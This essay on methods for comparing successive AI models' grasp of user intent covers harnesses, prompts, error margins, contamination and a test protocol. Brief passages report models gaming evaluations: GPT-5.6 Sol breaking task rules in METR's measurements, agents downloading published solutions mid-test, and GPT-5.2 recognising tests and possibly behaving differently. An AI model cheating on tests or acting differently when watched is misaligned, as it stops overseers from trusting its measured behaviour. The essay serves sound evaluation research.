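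Developers don't always use the same setting for every test. In a document on its August 2026 update to GPT‑5.6, OpenAI says it tested safety at the lowest setting, which accounts for most use, and capabilities at the highest. Both choices make sense, but the results don't show both how safe and how capable the model is at any one setting.

Matching the settings is also difficult, because "high" can mean different amounts of reasoning in two models. A tester could instead give both models the same budget or time limit. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra beat GPT‑6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, so matching the cost might have produced a larger gap. The tenant is unlikely to change the default settings, so comparing the models at those settings is probably most useful for her.

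### Harness and memory

*PolyWorkBench*, a test of long tasks in several languages, shows how an unmatched harness can make a new model look worse than the old one. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports these success rates for two successive Claude models:

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 69.8% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 12.6 points in Claude Code and 8.6 in Codex. But if one reviewer tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and another tried Opus 4.8 in Codex, the newer model would seem almost 10 points worse.

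Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when leading models work on long tasks. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a coding test in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standard harness differed by at most 4.9 points.

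Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most evidence of this kind comes from single runs, whose scores can differ by several points even when the set-up stays the same. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome on 13 per cent of 45 hard coding tasks, the same share as running an unchanged set-up again. Changing the model changed the outcome on 26 per cent.

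Liu and Han's result is a good reason to doubt small differences between harnesses, but they also found large ones in particular pairings of harness and model. A harness called OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. A tester therefore can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount. It is safer to run both models in the same harness and then repeat the comparison in another. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three leading models kept the same order in all three harness settings, which makes their ranking more convincing.

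These studies measure completed work. The harness may matter even more when measuring how well a model understands intent, because its memory can contain the detail that a user leaves out. In *π-BENCH*, removing earlier sessions made models noticeably less proactive. Both models should therefore get the same saved conversations. Even then, the cause of a difference in their scores may be unclear. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) uses invented histories with random codes because a model's writing style, its prior knowledge and the judge's habits can affect the score when the histories are real. The codes make the cause easier to find, but they remove most of what makes a real user's history hard to interpret.

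### Prompts written for the old model

Companies often spend months adjusting a prompt to one model's habits. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a customer-service product that handles 5.3 million chats a month and has to change models about once a year. The paper warns against judging a candidate model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the first model change at the company Tursio took a couple of months, and a structured procedure later cut this to a couple of weeks.

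A company can test both models with the old prompt to see what will happen on the day it switches, or tune a prompt for each model to see how well each could perform after some work. The second comparison is fair only if both prompts get equal effort. A developer who has refined the old model's prompt for a year and the new model's for an afternoon will probably underrate the new model.

The tenant doesn't tune her prompts, so testing both models on her own words is fair to her. But she may have learned to phrase her requests that way by using the old model. In the experiment with image generators, people adapted their prompts to the model they used, so a tester should collect requests from users of both models.

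### Separating understanding from skill

If a new model handles vague requests better, it may just be better at the work. To check, a tester can give each model a complete and an incomplete version of the same tasks, as Pu and colleagues did by deleting details. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on complete tasks | 70% | 85% |
| Success on incomplete tasks | 40% | 58% |
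| Points lost | 30 | 27 |
| Share of success kept | 57% | 68% |
| Factor by which the odds of success fall | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Three correct calculations from the same results can support different conclusions. A developer could say that the new model keeps 68 per cent of its performance when details are missing, up from 57 per cent for the old model. A sceptic could reply that the drop in success has barely shrunk, from 30 percentage points to 27. Measured by odds, missing details hurt the new model more, because its odds of success fall from 85:15 to 58:42, a larger proportional drop than the old model's fall from 70:30 to 40:60.

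The rules for counting successes can matter just as much. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluator METR estimated the length of tasks GPT‑5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if attempts that broke the rules counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

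If a model must both fill the gap and do the work, and these abilities are unrelated, the share kept equals the rate at which it fills gaps correctly. But they may well be related. Suppose the new model can do all 70 complete tasks that the old one could do, plus 15 more, and solves 58 tasks when they are incomplete. Suppose also that neither model solves an incomplete task that it fails when nothing is missing. If the gaps in the 15 extra tasks are so obvious that any model would fill them, the new model solves all 15 incomplete versions only because it is better at the work. That leaves 43 successes among the original 70 tasks, against the old model's 40, which is hardly an improvement. If it solves none of the 15 when they are incomplete, all 58 successes are among the original 70, which is a large improvement.

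The tester can find out which is closer to the truth by looking only at tasks that both models solve when the request leaves nothing out. Even a large gain on these tasks could come from a better default, so they should include some where the usual default is wrong, such as an email in which the tenant would rather not give a date.

The complete version of a prompt should add only the detail under test. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance because models struggled with long lists of instructions. Adding too many requirements to the complete version would therefore make the performance gap between it and the incomplete version look smaller than it is.

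Success rates can also miss other effects of missing information. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving the goal incomplete or ambiguous lowered completion by 57.2 points. Missing context mostly made the work more expensive, while unclear constraints led agents to violate more constraints. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies how clear the request is while keeping the environment and the safe action fixed. It records separately whether an agent acted on the wrong target or went too far. When an agent does nothing, it also records whether the agent asked a question, refused or returned nothing. If an old model deletes the wrong machine and a new one asks which machine to delete, both have a success rate of zero, even though the new model avoided deleting the user's files.

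### How large a difference has to be

GPT‑5.2‑pro passed 48.3 per cent of the 205 iPhone scenarios. Another 205 scenarios of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.483 × 0.517 / 205) ≈ 0.07

The margin is therefore about 7 percentage points. If a tester measured another model with a similar score on a different set of 205 scenarios, the margin for the difference between the two scores would be √2 times as large, or about 10 points.

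Giving both models the same scenarios narrows the margin of error in the comparison, because a scenario that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explained 32 per cent of the variation in results and the model only 2.7 per cent. Two models given different tasks could therefore get different scores mainly because one had easier tasks.

With the same tasks, only those that one model passes and the other fails affect the comparison. If the new model alone passes *b* of them and the old one alone passes *c*, the margin for the difference is:

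1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

GPT‑5.2‑pro passed 99 of the scenarios and GPT‑5 passed 92. If they disagreed on 26 per cent of scenarios, as two models typically did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, *b* would be about 30 and *c* about 23. The margin of error would then be about 7 points instead of 10, still well above the 3.4-point difference between the two models.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended such paired comparisons for language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured their benefit on many model pairs and found that, on many tests, the error in a paired difference is about as large as the error in one model's own score. This agrees with the 7 points above.

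Repeated runs can narrow the margin further. Wang separates chance variation in which questions a test contains from chance variation in how a model answers each one. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the second kind, but that kind is usually larger when both models get the same questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, he estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be told apart from chance if each is measured separately. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

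But ten answers to the tenant's email still test only one request, and so do ten rewordings of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all versions of a question as one unit, and cites a finding that the usual error estimates are 40 to 60 per cent too small. It also compares a model with itself. The true difference is then zero, so a test that shows a clear change is faulty.

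The change in a gap is harder to measure than a single score because it combines four scores. If each score in the invented example came from its own set of 200 tasks, the margin of error for the gap's change from 30 to 27 points would be about 13 points.

### Tests that wear out

A test of unstated wishes works only if the model hasn't already seen those wishes in training. Once a developer trains a model on the scenario about shared AirPods and its rubric, the model no longer has to work out that Mono Audio matters. Newer models are more exposed to this problem because their training data can include tests that didn't exist when developers trained the older ones. A newer model can therefore score higher without being better at inferring what users want.

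Developers worry about this too. After Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known software flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT‑5.6 Sol, so the progress was real in this case. Answers can also leak during a test. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published solution in 71 per cent of attempts.

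A test also stops being useful when models approach full marks. OpenAI linked GPT‑5.5's understanding of intent to its score of 98.0 per cent on a customer-service test, but the company's 2025 announcement for developers shows that GPT‑5 had already scored 96.7, leaving only 3.3 points for improvement. Testers who add harder software procedures may spread the scores out again without learning anything more about how well models understand intent.

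A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Digital Today reports that GPT‑5.2 identified OpenAI's standard evaluations as tests 99.72 per cent of the time. A short request with a hidden catch is fairly easy to recognise as a test, and a model that does so may check settings it would otherwise ignore. If the new model recognises such requests more often than the old one, its score will rise even if it is no better at noticing what ordinary users leave out.

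Tests that replay real conversations are much harder for a model to recognise. When OpenAI had GPT‑5.2 continue such conversations, the model classified only 5.12 per cent of them as tests, close to the 5.38 per cent it classified that way in actual use. OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT‑5.2 before it released GPT‑5.4, and later did the same for GPT‑5.6 Sol. A tester could use this method to study how well a model understands intent, but no user would be there to react to the new answer. The earlier messages would also contain the old model's misunderstandings and the user's attempts to correct them.

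### Missing models and missing results

Companies can withdraw old models before anyone has tested them properly. OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol in July 2026, and unwire.hk reports that the company will withdraw it from ChatGPT and Codex on 23 December. A tester can save its answers, but they can't show how it would have responded to new requests or follow-up questions. After a withdrawal, people who say that the new model understands them better may be relying only on memory.

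Developers also choose which results to emphasise. OpenAI led its news about GPT‑6.2 with better instruction following, while the model's lower score on departing from default behaviour appeared in the evaluation report. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT‑6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, Fable's score excluded nine tasks that another model had taken over, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Leaving them out is reasonable, but Fable's average may then come from an easier or harder set of tasks than Astra's.

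Choosing which comparisons to publish can mislead readers even when every published figure is accurate. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons between two equally good models and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore adjusts for every comparison made, not just those the tester wants to report, but this only helps if the tester discloses them all.

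### A protocol for a fair comparison

A tester who wants to know whether a new model understands its users better could proceed as follows:

1. Collect requests that people have already sent for their own purposes, together with the files and messages they relied on. Include users of both models, and don't publish the requests.
2. Before anyone sees a new answer, ask each person to write down what would make it acceptable and what would spoil it.
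3. Make a complete version of each request by adding the details that it left out.
4. Give both models the same harness, memory and tools, with comparable reasoning settings, and record the exact versions.
5. Run every version several times in fresh conversations, and compare the old model with itself as a check.
6. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and have the person who made the request judge them. If a model asks a question, let that person answer it, and count the time this takes.
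7. Choose the main measure in advance. Afterwards, publish all the results, including the requests that only the old model handled well.

A test with 100 people and four requests each would have 400 requests. With two versions, two models and five runs, it would produce 8,000 answers. Claude Opus 5.5 cost Liu and Han about 40 cents per attempt on hard coding tasks. At that price, the 8,000 answers would cost $3,200, but requests to shorten emails would be much cheaper.

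Finding people with enough time is harder. Each person would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to read all 80 answers to their four requests, at two minutes an answer. They could instead judge one answer from each model to each version of each request, which would take about half an hour, and a model judge could apply their criteria to the rest. The tester could then use the person's verdicts to check whether the model judge is biased towards one model's style.

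Wang's rule gives a margin of about 5 points for the difference between the models, before averaging the repeated runs. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because four requests from the same person are likely to have something in common. The design could detect a large improvement, but not the small ones that often separate successive releases.

It is also only partly possible to keep the requests private. Testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer, so the tester has to trust the company not to train on them. Publishing examples of failures reveals more of the requests. One solution is to publish some requests after each round of testing, with permission from the people who wrote them, and replace them with new ones.

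Criteria written in advance work better for the tenant than for the baker, who hadn't decided what logo she wanted. Her verdict afterwards may partly reflect how well the model draws, not just how well it understood her. Blinding is also imperfect, because regular users may recognise a model by its style.

Matched settings also make the test differ from ordinary use. If a developer improves the memory and the model together, a test with identical memory will leave out part of what users gain. The tester can also compare the two complete products, each with its own harness and default settings. The tenant would then know which product to choose for her next email, though not whether the model was the reason.
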